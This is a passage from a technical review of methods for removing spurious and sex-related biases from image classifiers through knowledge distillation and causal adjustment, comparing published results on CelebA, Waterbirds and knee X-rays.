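DiDAE is hundreds of times faster than SCE on faces but only about 17 times faster on tissue. It also corrects the classifier better on blond hair, although SCE changed the classifier's prediction far more often. SCE frequently did so by painting masks and odd textures onto the face, which gives the classifier little information about hair or sex. If the uncorrected classifier still had an AGA of 72.7%, DiDAE's gain of 35.5% would bring it to about 82.4%, compared with 79.1% for SCE and 77.5% for DFR in the 2025 table. DiDAE's figure is an average over four runs with a standard deviation of 2.3, while SCE's comes from a single run. On Camelyon17 the standard deviation is 10.0, so DiDAE's lead there is much less certain.

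Much of the improvement on faces came from reconstructing the original photograph more accurately. The January version had a gain of 20.4% on blond hair, slightly below SCE's. In one run of the October system, switching to a reconstruction method that preserves the original exactly raised the gain on blond hair from 21.3% to 32.7%, but lowered the gain on squares from 88.6% to 79.2%.

The dictionary for the blond-hair test had two directions, fitted to CelebA's labels for blond hair and for sex. Somebody therefore had to know that sex was the likely problem and have photographs labelled for it, which CFKD was supposed to avoid. On squares, a dictionary built without labels did almost as well, with a gain of 78.2% compared with 79.2%, but there is no such result for faces.

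DiDAE also reduces the teacher's work, because a person can label a whole direction as relevant or spurious instead of judging every image. This did not reduce the gain on squares, but on blond hair the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions were less cleanly separated and each label applied to every edit along its direction.

For classifiers that consist of a single layer on top of CLIP, an alternative that takes less work is to delete the direction for sex from CLIP's embeddings and retrain the layer. Its gain on blond hair was 22.6%, compared with 70.6% for CFKD. The proposed explanation is that CLIP stores the same concept in several overlapping directions, so deleting one leaves the others, whereas editing a photograph changes them all at once.

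The October version can also search for spurious features that nobody has named. It ranks the 6,144 concepts in a public dictionary by how often editing an image along each one changes the classifier's answer. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the ranking turned up graffiti, which earlier researchers had found, and the previously unreported feature of rail tracks. Correcting for the tracks raised AGA from 96.4% to 97.2%. But the test set had only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the classifier got one of each wrong, so correcting its answer on a single photograph would account for a change of that size. On a harder task, distinguishing crocodiles from lizards despite their surroundings, AGA rose from 57% to 64%. None of the ranking tests used photographs of people, so it is unknown whether the search would detect a face classifier's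 reliance on sex, age or skin colour.

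## Can causal adjustment remove bias without edited images?

CKD and CFKD both need software that can change one thing in a photograph without changing the rest, and that software often fails on faces. Backdoor adjustment needs no new images. It averages predictions over the values of a confounder in fixed proportions, and researchers have tried applying it to a network's features and outputs. Rule Eraser and TIPMI use other causal arguments. Rule Eraser subtracts the bias from a trained classifier's output, and TIPMI trains the teacher on measurements that the bias doesn't affect.

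### Two contexts, two answers

Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from cats using only the shape of their ears. It has 1,000 training photographs, half taken on lawns and half in living rooms.

| | Floppy ears | Dogs among them | Pointed ears | Dogs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On grass | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Indoors | 100 | 50 (50%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Of the 500 animals with floppy ears, 410 are dogs, so the ordinary prediction is 82%. This equals 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, where the weights 0.8 and 0.2 are P(z | x), the mix of contexts among floppy-eared animals. The adjustment replaces these weights with P(z), the mix in the whole set, which gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. For pointed ears, the prediction rises from 28% to 40%. The difference between floppy and pointed ears shrinks from 54 points to 30 because the adjustment removes the 24 points that came from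 the grass. The remaining 30 points are the difference the ears make within each context.

This works because the context of every photograph was recorded and there is no other confounder. Both kinds of ear must also appear in both contexts. Without photographs of floppy-eared animals indoors, there would be no figure to put in place of the 50%.

That last condition is a problem for image classifiers. If x is a whole photograph rather than just an ear shape, it includes the lawn. P(dog | this photograph, indoors) would then require a picture of a lawn taken in a living room, which no amount of data will supply. Adjusting for context in images therefore means replacing either the photograph or the context with something else, and whether the result is still an adjustment depends on the replacement.

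### The teacher's outputs as context

Deng and Zhang (2021) introduced CID (comprehensive, interventional distillation) in *Comprehensive Knowledge Distillation with Causal Intervention*, and believed they were the first to use causal inference in distillation for model compression. They start with a teacher trained on images that show dogs mostly on grass and cats mostly indoors. The teacher misclassifies a cat on grass as a dog, and a student that copies the teacher makes the same mistake.

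In their diagram, the confounder is "prior knowledge", meaning the trained teacher together with the contexts in its training data. It influences the image, and it also influences the prediction through a representation of the image's context. To adjust for it, CID needs a list of contexts, and it uses the classes. The context for "dog" is the centre of the dog class, an average of image features weighted by the teacher's probability that each image shows a dog. With f(X) for the student's features, cᵢ for the centre of class i and aᵢ for the softened probability of class i:

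P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | f(X), aᵢ · cᵢ) · P(cᵢ), summed over the classes i

Deng and Zhang present the teacher's softened outputs as a description of how much of each context an image contains, and CID also uses them as Hinton and colleagues did, as targets for the student. The student learns to reproduce them so that it can supply aᵢ itself. Other parts of the loss train it to copy the teacher's last-layer features and the similarities between images of the same class. If the teacher gives a blond woman a 98% probability of being blond and a blond man 60%, CID still pushes the student towards both figures.

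Calculating the sum would mean running the last layer once for every class. CID averages the contexts first and runs it once:

P(Y | do(X)) ≈ P(Y | f(X), Σ P(cᵢ) · aᵢ · cᵢ)

This approximation, the normalised weighted geometric mean, averages the raw scores behind the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. In the example with ears, it would combine 90% and 50% into 75% instead of 70%, a tolerable error.

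The weights are a bigger problem. When all classes are equally common, P(cᵢ) is the same for each class, so the last layer can absorb it, leaving only aᵢ, which depends on the image. A photograph with softened outputs of 90% "dog" and 10% "cat" gets nine times as much of the dog context as of the cat context. In the worked example, by contrast, grass and indoors had equal weight whatever the animal looked like. So CID computes something closer to the ordinary prediction, which weights contexts by P(z | x), than to the adjusted one.

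CID also does not observe the contexts. The centre of the dog class mixes the dogs with whatever usually surrounds them. For blond hair, the two "contexts" would be the average blond person and the average non-blond person, so adjusting for them would adjust for hair colour, which is the target, and not for sex. Deng and Zhang do not test the diagram. The main limitation they acknowledge is that the teacher's and the student's training data must come from the same distribution.

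CID compresses networks well. On CIFAR-100, a small student reached 76.55%, compared with 73.26% without a teacher, 74.92% with standard distillation and 75.61% for the teacher. Removing the intervention lowered accuracy by 0.70 points, while no longer copying the teacher's features lowered it by 1.51. On ImageNet, CID reached 71.9%, standard distillation 70.7% and the best competing method 71.7%. But these are overall accuracies on ordinary test sets. Deng and Zhang didn't test their student on dogs indoors or cats on grass, the example they used to motivate the method.

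### Adjustment without the original data

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *De-confounded Data-free Knowledge Distillation for Handling Distribution Shifts*, apply the same formula when the teacher's training data are private. The student then has to learn from substitute images, either generated or collected elsewhere, which differ from the originals in quality and in how common each class is. Their method, KDCI (Knowledge Distillation Causal Intervention), treats this difference as the confounder. It sorts the teacher's outputs on the substitute images into clusters and adds a correction to the student's prediction:

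F = Σ λᵢ · zᵢ · P(zᵢ), summed over the clusters i

Here zᵢ is the centre of a cluster, P(zᵢ) is that cluster's share of the substitute images, and λᵢ is a learned weight that depends on the image. The effective weights therefore vary with the image, as in CID. The shares describe the substitute images, not the originals, which are unavailable in this setting.

KDCI improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 3 to 5 points on average, and by much more for some weak baselines. In one case it raised accuracy from 61.32% to 74.59%. Accuracy was still 72.66% without P(zᵢ), and 72.81% with random vectors in place of the cluster centres. Each change left more than 85% of the gain, so most of it can't have come from the adjustment. With a different baseline, random vectors eliminated the entire gain.

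Both CID and KDCI deal with shifts in context or in the training data. Neither paper includes a fairness test.

### Subtracting the biased rule

In *Inference-Time Rule Eraser*, Zhang, Lu and Sang (2024) consider a classifier that nobody outside the company running it can retrain. Users send it a photograph and get back probabilities, which Eraser corrects.

The derivation uses Bayes' rule. Let b be the person's sex and y a label. The classifier's output for a photograph x is then

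p(y | x) = p(x | y, b) · p(y | b) / p(x | b)

The term p(x | y, b) measures how typical the photograph is of people with that label and sex. The term p(y | b) is how common the label is among people of that sex in the training data, and this is what Zhang and colleagues call the biased rule. In fair training data, all k labels would be equally common for each sex, so p(y | b) would be 1/k. If photographs of blond men look the same in both sets of data, and likewise for every other group, the fair output follows from the biased one:

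fair p(y | x) = [ p(y | x) / p(y | b) ] / Σ [ p(j | x) / p(j | b) ], summed over the labels j

The other terms are the same for every label and cancel. On a logarithmic scale the division is a subtraction.

In the thousand invented faces, 4% of the men and 96% of the women are blond. If the classifier gives a blond man only a 20% probability of being blond, dividing each probability by the share of men with that hair color gives 0.20 / 0.04 = 5 for "blond" and 0.80 / 0.96 = 0.83 for "not blond", which rescale to 86% and 14%. For a woman whose hat hides her hair, the classifier can use only her sex, so it gives a 96% probability of being blond, which the correction lowers to 50%.

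The theorem applies only if the classifier's outputs are accurate probabilities, and a network that has memorised its training photographs may not produce them. Even an exact correction doesn't guarantee equalized odds. If blond hair is harder to recognise on men because it is shorter, the corrected classifier will still make more mistakes on blond men than on blond women.

### Distilling the rule into a second network

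Zhang and colleagues can't look up p(y | b), because the training data are private. They estimate it from a calibration set, a smaller collection of photographs labelled for both target and sex. For each photograph x, they take photographs x′ of people of the same sex with the other label, and average the classifier's outputs M on a logarithmic scale:

rule(x) = softmax( ½ · ( log M(x) + log M(x′) ) )

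Softmax rescales the result into probabilities. If the classifier gives a blond man 20% and a typical non-blond man 1%, the rule for men gives 4.8%, close to the true 4%. CKD averages over the two sexes to cancel the effect of sex and keep that of hair. Eraser instead averages over hair colours to isolate the effect of sex, so it can use any real photograph of another man.

A small "patch" network then learns to predict the rule from the photograph alone. A program divides the classifier's output by the patch network's output, so no one has to state the person's sex. With two labels, this amounts to giving each sex its own cut-off, about halfway between the classifier's typical scores for blond and non-blond people of that sex. The corrected classifier still relies on sex, because it uses one network's response to sex to cancel the other's. The two responses may change by different amounts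 when someone edits a face, and Zhang and colleagues don't report counterfactual disparity.

They use causal terms loosely, calling the path from the image through the target features to the output a backdoor path, although every arrow on it points forward from the image. There is a true backdoor path only if the cause under study is the sex features rather than the image. That path runs from the sex features back to the image, then forward through the hair features to the output. Averaging equally over hair colours is then close to a real backdoor adjustment, with the target as the confounder and a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one. Unlike CID and KDCI, Eraser has labels for the variables it needs. But any other difference between the men and the women, such as hair length or make-up, becomes part of the rule along with sex.

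### What Eraser achieved on faces

The tests used an ordinary ResNet-34 as the deployed classifier and a smaller ResNet-18 as the patch. A sixth of each training set was used for calibration. "Bias" is the accuracy gap between sensitive groups, averaged over the labels. DEO is the larger gap instead of the average, so with two labels and two groups it is between one and two times the bias. DFR is included for comparison.

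| AGA (%) / worst-group accuracy (%) / bias (points) | Original classifier | DFR | Eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, big nose; sex | 69.48 / 36.45 / 23.26 | 70.15 / 47.64 / 20.83 | 75.14 / 71.52 / 3.72 |
| CelebA, blond hair; sex | 82.39 / 46.13 / 22.06 | 89.49 / 78.35 / 12.25 | 91.54 / 85.64 / 6.24 |
| CelebA, attractive; sex | 76.85 / 66.20 / 20.92 | 77.61 / 68.39 / 18.34 | 78.76 / 75.73 / 2.30 |
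| UTKFace, gender; ethnicity | 86.59 / 72.61 / 18.28 | 87.98 / 78.05 / 11.05 | 90.09 / 85.03 / 5.40 |

These are large improvements, and results varied between runs by well under a point. On blond hair, Eraser's bias of 6.24 points means a DEO of at most 12.5, slightly below the 13.23 that CKD had in a different set-up. Some other methods were fairer but less accurate. An older method that randomly changes some predictions to equalise the odds had a bias of 0.70 on blond hair, but its AGA was only 71.86%, and it requires each person's sex at prediction time.

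Zhang and colleagues report only group figures, so the table doesn't show how much overall accuracy Eraser loses. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so a classifier that uses sex as a cue gains a little accuracy, and Eraser loses that gain. Group averages can therefore rise while overall accuracy falls.

DFR's weak results on big noses and attractiveness are also surprising. If the features reveal sex, DFR can retrain the last layer to use a different cut-off for each sex, which is most of what Eraser does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that target and bias features are more entangled in these two tasks. DFR may also have been tuned less carefully, so the margin over DFR may not hold in other set-ups.

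Zhang and colleagues deliberately made a classifier more biased by training it to recognise sex as well as blond hair. The correction raised its worst-group accuracy from 38.93% to 88.35%, higher than for the ordinary classifier. This fits the theory, because the derivation assumes that the classifier makes full use of sex, and this one probably came closer to doing so.

Eraser also worked when the calibration photographs came from another collection. With a patch trained on LFW and tested on CelebA, bias on blond hair was 6.72 points and worst-group accuracy was 84.41%. Eraser still removed more than half of the bias with only about 160 labeled calibration photographs, though a set that size in CelebA's proportions would include only one or two blond men.

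To remove two biases at once, Zhang and colleagues subtract a patch for each. On composite pictures of cars with a misleading background and a misleading nearby object, this raised worst-group accuracy from 28.05% to 77.82%. By Bayes' rule, separate subtractions are exact only if the two biases are independent once the label is known. This independence would need checking before using the method on sex and age together.

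### A teacher that never sees the shortcut

Zapzalka and Makar use a mediator, a variable on the causal path from the label to the image, so they don't need to observe the confounder. Osteoarthritis, for example, narrows the space in a knee joint, which shows on an X-ray. A hospital's metal token also shows on the X-ray and may be more common among sick patients, but it doesn't change the joint. A measurement of the joint space therefore gives information about the disease, and about the token only through the token's link to the disease. Experts can supply such measurements for a training set, though not for every future patient.

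Their method, TIPMI, trains a teacher to predict the diagnosis Y from the measurements M alone. The student sees only the X-ray X and learns to reproduce the teacher's output:

L = (1/n) · Σ ( f(xᵢ) − g(mᵢ) )², where g(m) estimates E[Y | M = m]

Zapzalka and Makar use cross-fitting to keep the teacher from memorising the diagnoses. They split the data into parts and, for each part, train a separate teacher on all the others.

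The proof of invariance assumes that the measurements can be read off the X-ray exactly, so that M = π(X) for some function π. The best student is then f(x) = g(π(x)). Adding or removing a token doesn't change the joint, so the measurements and the prediction stay the same. The same holds for any other shortcut that doesn't change the joint, including ones nobody has identified.

Zapzalka and Makar also assume that the measurements capture everything the disease does to the image. If they don't, the student misses some signs of disease and loses accuracy, but it stays invariant. The problem is worse if the measurements can't be read off the image. On a blurred X-ray, the student has to estimate the joint space, and a token that is more common among sick patients improves the estimate. The student then learns the shortcut, even from a perfect teacher.

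Zapzalka and Makar's claim that TIPMI works even if some combinations of shortcut and label never occur in training is only partly true. Suppose every diseased knee has a token, no healthy knee does, and the measurements identify the disease perfectly. The teacher then outputs 1 for every X-ray with a token and 0 for every X-ray without one, so a student can match it perfectly by detecting only tokens. Matching the teacher requires information from the joint only if the teacher's outputs vary among X-rays with tokens, for example 0.9 for a severe case and 0.6 for a borderline one.

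This may be why cross-fitting mattered in the experiments. Without it, a large teacher can fit the training labels almost exactly, so its outputs add little information beyond the labels. Cross-fitting made a big difference on Waterbirds, where both networks were large and the teacher received each bird cut out against a black background. It made no difference on 4,982 knee X-rays, where a small teacher received 16 joint measurements.

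In the hardest tests, the shortcut matched the label in every training image. In the knee X-rays, the shortcut was a black box drawn to imitate a token. TIPMI did about as well as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights when the test images had the same pattern, and better whenever they didn't. Group DRO did no better than ordinary training, because two of the four groups it needs were empty. In a third experiment, on food reviews, the mediator was each review's summary, which Zapzalka and Makar expected to be incomplete. TIPMI still did better on most test sets, but worse on those most like the training data.

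A second theorem bounds how far a teacher can overfit in a simplified linear setting. The bound is proportional to B∥/√n for TIPMI and to √(B∥² + B⊥²)/√n for a teacher that sees the whole image, where B∥ is the size of the relevant part of the input, B⊥ is the size of the irrelevant part, and n is the number of examples. If the two parts were equally large, the whole-image teacher would need twice as many examples to reach the same bound. These are upper limits, so actual errors could differ by less.

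In the full version of 2026, Zapzalka and Makar add a simpler alternative, the Mediator Bottleneck Model. One network predicts the mediator from the image, and another predicts the label from the mediator. This avoids distillation but requires running two potentially large networks for every prediction, while TIPMI needs only one. Their theoretical claim is also more modest than in the 2024 version, covering invariance to "an unknown shortcut" rather than to several.

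None of these experiments involved a sensitive attribute, and on faces a suitable mediator may be hard to find. If the task were to detect blond hair, a cut-out of the hair would show its length as well as its colour, and length is a clue to the person's sex. Using only the colour would be safer. In medicine, sex or age may affect the mediator. If women's joints were narrower than men's at the same stage of disease, the teacher would learn that difference and pass it on to the student.

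The diagram also can't be fully checked against data. Zapzalka and Makar acknowledge that nobody can verify counterfactual invariance without counterfactual examples, which don't exist. Researchers usually test a consequence of it instead, such as whether predictions are unrelated to the shortcut among images with the same label. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that passing such tests gives little assurance of invariance. No set of independence conditions implies invariance, and when all variables are discrete, invariant models make up a vanishingly small part of those that pass. Requiring the student to match a teacher that is given only the mediator is stricter than any of these tests, but it still relies on an expert's judgment that the shortcut doesn't affect the mediator.

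## Does a debiased teacher produce a debiased student?

A TIPMI student can learn a shortcut from a teacher that never saw it, and ordinary distillation can also produce a biased student from a debiased teacher. In *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, Jiwoon Lee and Jaeho Lee trained a large network with Group DRO to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. They then distilled it into a smaller network, giving equal weight to the teacher's outputs and the true labels. The student had higher overall accuracy than the teacher (95.6% compared with 92.9%) but much lower worst-group accuracy (62.0% compared with 90.7%).

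### How a teacher's bias reaches the student

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, show what a single step of distillation passes on. They wrote the derivation for language models, but it holds for any classifier that copies a teacher's probabilities. Write p_S and p_T for the student's and the teacher's probabilities, both softened at temperature τ. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's raw scores is

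τ · (p_S − p_T)

Training moves against the gradient, so the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's. Now imagine many versions of the same photograph that differ only in their spurious features. Let π be the teacher's average output over all the versions, and let s be the amount by which its output for this version differs from that average, so that p_T = π + s. The change to the student's weights is then proportional to

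(π − p_S) · J + s · J

where J records how each weight in the student affects each score. The first term pulls the student towards the part of the teacher's answer that doesn't depend on the spurious features. The second adds the part that does. The split is exact, because the gradient is linear in the teacher's probabilities.

Suppose the teacher gives a blond man an 80% probability of being blond, and gives 96% to a copy of him edited to look female. The average, π, is 88%, and the effect of apparent gender, s, is −8 points for the man and +8 for the copy. If the student currently gives the man 60%, it is trained to close a gap of 20 points, which is 28 points towards the average minus 8 for looking male. The gap closes only when the student also gives him 80%, and by then it has copied the whole penalty. CKD avoids this by averaging the teacher's responses to the two versions, which cancels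 s. However, π still includes the teacher's reliance on anything the edits leave unchanged, such as hair length.

### Why a sound teacher isn't enough

The derivation explains how a biased teacher passes on its bias, but Lee and Lee's teacher had little bias to pass on. A student can still become biased because the loss measures only whether its outputs match the teacher's, not how it arrived at them. A perfect teacher might give every blond person a 95% chance of being blond and everyone else 5%. On the thousand invented faces, a student can match those outputs on 960 photographs by looking only at sex. The teacher's output for a blond woman doesn't show whether it was based on her hair or her sex. Only the other 40 photographs show that it was based on hair, and a small network may not have the capacity to fit them along with the rest.

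Copying the teacher's features instead of its outputs doesn't solve this. In one of Lee and Lee's experiments on Waterbirds, the student used the teacher's last layer and learned to reproduce the features that feed into it. The student's accuracy stayed closer to the teacher's in the two groups with the most training examples, going from 93.4% for the teacher to 89.4% for the student in one and from 91.7% to 92.1% in the other. In the two rare groups, where the background doesn't match the bird, it fell from 91.0% to 84.6% and from 90.8% to 71.4%.

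Including the true labels in the student's loss can lower its worst-group accuracy, even though the labels are correct. When Lee and Lee removed them and trained the student only on the teacher's outputs, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.0% to 84.4% on CelebA and from 67.9% to 84.9% on Waterbirds. A likely explanation is that the loss on a true label keeps falling as the student's confidence approaches 100%, so the student can keep lowering its loss on blond women by using their sex to become more confident that they are blond. A teacher's output is a finite target, and once the student matches it on the common images, most of the remaining loss comes from the rare ones.

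Transfer can be uneven even when every class is equally common in the data. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that distillation significantly changed accuracy on up to 41% of the classes in such balanced image datasets, though some of those changes may have been improvements.

### Does the size of the networks matter?

Jiali Cheng, Chirag Agarwal and Hadi Amiri ran the broadest comparison, in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* They used five sizes of each type of network, which for images were ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers and vision transformers with 12 to 32 layers. They trained every size with several debiasing methods, including DFR, then distilled each network into every smaller size and into a fresh network of its own size. They repeated each experiment three times.

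This allowed two comparisons. Comparing the student with its teacher shows how much of the debiasing the student retains. Comparing it with a network of the same size that had the same debiasing but no teacher shows whether distillation helped.

Students usually had lower overall and worst-group accuracy than their teachers. Averaged over all the data sets, two of which are text, they trailed by 5.1 points on ordinary test data and 7.3 points on the hard cases (for images, the group with the lowest accuracy). So most of the loss on hard cases was a general loss of accuracy, and only 2.2 points were specific to them. Cheng and colleagues report a much larger change in the gap between the two kinds of test, 12.7 points, but that figure doesn't follow from their own averages.

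The only published results for images alone are averages over CelebA and Waterbirds, so there is no separate result for faces. In 13 of the 15 pairings of teacher and student size, the student had lower worst-group accuracy than the same network debiased without a teacher, although distillation generally raised overall accuracy by a point or two. In the other two pairings, which combined the largest teacher with one of the two largest students, distillation improved worst-group accuracy by about half a point. The smallest student lost about half a point of worst-group accuracy with a teacher its own size, roughly 2, 3 and 7 points with the next three sizes of teacher, and about 2 points with the largest. A larger teacher therefore didn't reliably help, and teachers similar in size to the student worked best.

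Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small network can't imitate a much larger one, and that debiasing and distilling at the same time makes training harder. They tried three remedies. Training on data balanced across groups cut the teacher's lead on hard cases from 7.3 points to 5.4, again averaged over text and images. Distilling in stages, each time into the next size down, cut it to 5.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights cut it to 6.5. Balanced data worked best, but for images it requires group labels.

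### Transplanting the last layer

Lee and Lee designed DeTT (Debiasing by Teacher Transplanting) for training images without group labels. The idea comes from DFR, which can debias a network by retraining only its last layer. This suggests that debiasing depends heavily on that layer, so DeTT copies the teacher's last layer into the student and freezes it.

The layers don't fit together directly, because a ResNet-50 teacher computes 2,048 features and a ResNet-18 student only 512. A small trainable module Π, called a projector, converts one list into the other. With φ_S and φ_T for the student's and the teacher's features and g_T for the teacher's last layer, the student's answer to a photograph x is g_T(Π(φ_S(x))), and its loss is

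L = average of w(x) · ‖ Π(φ_S(x)) − φ_T(x) ‖²

The weight w(x) is meant to make rare images count more. To find them without group labels, DeTT uses a step from an earlier method, Just Train Twice (JTT). It trains a separate network in the ordinary way, stops early, and collects the training images that network misclassifies. These include blond men, because a network that follows the sex rule gets them wrong. DeTT gives all the misclassified images a weight of 50 and the rest a weight of 1.

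The table shows what each part contributed. Every student is a ResNet-18 with the same projector, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Student, ordinary training without a teacher | 33.8 | 44.1 |
| Distillation, half the weight on true labels | 67.9 | 62.0 |
| Distillation, no true labels | 84.9 | 84.4 |
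| Distillation, no true labels, reweighted | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| Transplanted layer, not reweighted | 71.4 | 89.0 |
| DeTT (transplanted layer, reweighted) | 87.5 | 89.5 |

The transplant isn't the main reason DeTT works. Ordinary distillation with the same reweighting came within 1.2 points of DeTT on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, which is within the variation between runs. Without the reweighting, the transplant did much worse than ordinary distillation on Waterbirds. A frozen last layer is fair only if it receives the features it was trained on, and the student reproduced those features poorly for the rare groups.

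The choice of weight also matters. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 76.6% with a weight of 5 and 84.7% with a weight of 20. The best value, 50, was the largest Lee and Lee tried. They chose the weight using validation images with group labels, so DeTT still needs a small labelled set.

### Using the student's own early mistakes

Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, use the student itself to find rare images. Like Debiasify, their method, DEDIER, relies on the tendency of simple spurious features to appear in a network's early layers. They attach a small classifier to an early layer to predict the target. After one epoch of training on Waterbirds, this early readout misclassified almost every bird on the wrong background, while the final layer already got many of them right.

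The early readout also makes plenty of other mistakes. Only 10% to 20% of the images it got wrong were from the rarest group. DEDIER therefore takes its confidence into account as well. The margin m is the difference between the readout's two highest probabilities, and the weight of an image is

w = 1 if the early readout is right, and w = exp(β · m^α) if it is wrong

This weight multiplies the image's distillation loss. The readout retrains after every epoch, so the weights change as the student improves, whereas DeTT's weights stay fixed.

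For CelebA, Tiwari and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 3.5. If the readout gives a blond man a 95% probability of not being blond, the margin is 0.9 and his photograph gets a weight of about 32. At a probability of 55%, the margin is 0.1 and the weight is still about 16. The corresponding weights on Waterbirds are 53 and 35. The readout's confidence therefore affects the weight less than the description suggests, and these settings come fairly close to DeTT, which gives every mistake the same fixed weight.

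The readout correctly gave blond men the most weight without using sex labels. Their average weight was 19.5, compared with 7.8 for blond women, 2.0 for women who weren't blond and 1.3 for men who weren't blond. By these averages, blond men's share of the total weight rose from under 1% to about 6%.

DEDIER uses the true labels to decide when the readout is wrong, but not as targets for the student. Tiwari and colleagues also used validation images with group labels to choose the settings and decide when to stop training.

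### Choosing among several teachers

Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, found that distilling from several debiased teachers can reduce a student's worst-group accuracy, even though averaging the predictions of several networks often improves it. They trained ResNet-50 teachers, debiased each with DFR, and distilled the average output of ten of them into a ResNet-18. The student's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.4%, compared with 90.1% for a typical teacher and 88.9% for a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher and debiased with DFR.

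Their method, AGRE-KD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It needs a deliberately biased network b, for which any ordinarily trained one will do. For each photograph, it calculates how the student's weights would change if the student copied teacher t, and how they would change if it copied b. The teacher's weight depends on the cosine of the angle between those two directions:

W_t = 1 − cos( gradient for teacher t, gradient for the biased network b )

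A teacher gets a weight of 0 if it pulls the student in the same direction as the biased network does, and a weight of 2 if it pulls in the opposite direction. The student's loss is the weighted average of its distillation losses and doesn't use true labels.

With only two classes, the formula is crude because it can give each teacher a weight of only 0 or 2 for a given photograph. By the derivation above, each gradient is (p_S − p_T) · J, and any excess in the probability of "blond" is matched by an equal shortfall in the probability of "not blond". The gradients for all teachers therefore lie along a single line, and the cosine can only be 1 or −1. Suppose the student gives a blond man 50%, the biased network gives him 20%, and two teachers give him 90% and 30%. The first teacher gets a weight of 2, and the second gets a weight of 0 because, like the biased network, it would lower the student's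 estimate. If every teacher would move the student's estimate in the same direction as the biased network, all the weights are zero and the formula breaks down, unless the software first averages gradients over a batch of photographs, which also allows cosines between −1 and 1.

AGRE-KD therefore pushes the student away from the biased network whether or not that network classifies the photograph correctly. Only about 15% of CelebA's training faces are blond, so an ordinary network tends to predict "not blond" too often, and moving the student away from it makes the student predict "blond" more often. The published group accuracies fit this. With five teachers, AGRE-KD correctly classified 91.6% of blond men and 95.0% of blond women, compared with 87.5% and 93.9% for plain averaging. It was less accurate than averaging on people who aren't blond, by 1.8 points for men and 1.4 for women. Some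 of the gain for blond men therefore came from a general shift towards "blond", although they gained much more than blond women did.

The method helps most when the teachers differ. Kenfack and colleagues report that when only one of five teachers was debiased, it kept worst-group accuracy far higher than other ways of combining teachers did. When all ten teachers were biased, it reached 37.6% on CelebA, about the same as the teachers, while plain averaging reached 28.8%.

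### How close the students came to their teachers

| Worst-group accuracy (%), Waterbirds / CelebA | Teacher | Student debiased without a teacher | Plain distillation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTT (2023) | 90.8 / 90.7 | 81.1 / 86.4 | 84.9 / 84.4 | 87.5 / 89.5 |
| DEDIER (2023) | 91.4 / 90.0 | 81.1 / 86.4 | 84.9 / 84.4 | 89.8 / 89.6 |
| AGRE-KD (2024) | 90.9 / 90.1 | 86.7 / 88.9 | 82.9 / 83.4 | 87.9 / 91.9 |

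Plain distillation here means training the student on the teacher's outputs without true labels. The students debiased without a teacher used Group DRO in the first two rows and DFR in the third.

All three remedies recovered much of what plain distillation lost, but we can't tell from the table which is best. Tiwari and colleagues evidently reused Lee and Lee's comparison figures for DEDIER, because the two sets are identical, including the standard deviations, even though DEDIER used a different teacher. On CelebA, DEDIER's lead over DeTT is 0.1 points, which amounts to less than one of the 180 blond men in the test set. AGRE-KD's lead over a student debiased by DFR alone is 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 3.0 on CelebA, but the DFR student's results had standard deviations of 1.9 and 2.9 points over three runs.

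The students' overall accuracy on CelebA was 2.7 to 3.8 points lower than an ordinary small network's. Most of that drop came from the teachers, because making them fairer had already lowered their overall accuracy.

The group accuracies also give a rough estimate of DEO. Among blond people, the accuracy gap between women and men was 3.1 points for both DeTT and DEDIER, and 3.4 for AGRE-KD with five teachers. The gaps were smaller among people who aren't blond. CKD had a DEO of 13.23 points on the same task, though in a different set-up and with an ordinary teacher. Starting from a debiased teacher therefore looks like a strong option for group fairness. None of the three studies measured CD, so it is unknown how often these students' predictions would change if someone edited the person's sex.

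### When the transfer worked

A student as large as its teacher kept almost all of the teacher's fairness, even without a remedy. When Kenfack and colleagues used plain averaging of the teachers, replacing the ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy from 82.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds, less than a point below the teachers, and from 83.4% to 88.3% on CelebA. This fits the pattern Cheng and colleagues found, but it doesn't help when the goal of distillation is a smaller network.

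Smaller students did well when the rare groups had enough influence on training, and the number of rare images seems to matter more than their share. Copying features without reweighting worked on CelebA, where the training set has 1,387 images of blond men, less than 1% of the total. It failed on Waterbirds, where the rarest group makes up a slightly larger share but has only 56 images. Lee and Lee also tried copying the features on ImageNet photographs, which are unrelated to either task, instead of the training images. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.4% to 82.1%, so unrelated images worked better than biased ones there, but lowered it on CelebA from 89.0% to 80.6%.

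The teacher's debiasing also has to be reflected in its features for the training images, because the student learns from those. Lee and Lee repeated their experiment with a teacher debiased by JTT. On Waterbirds, this teacher had a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%, but the DeTT student reached only 77.0%, below the 80.5% of a small network trained with JTT and no teacher. Both teacher and student had classified every training image correctly, which Lee and Lee take as a sign of overfitting. A teacher that has memorised its rare training images may produce features for them that don't help the student classify new ones. On CelebA, the JTT teacher was weaker, at 77.2%, and the DeTT student slightly exceeded it, at 78.9%.

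The best results all depended on images labelled by group. The Group DRO teachers needed these labels for the whole training set, and the DFR teachers needed them for a smaller balanced set. DeTT, DEDIER and AGRE-KD do not need group labels on the images used for distillation, but the fairness they pass on came from group labels used to train the teacher.

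## Is a teacher needed at all?

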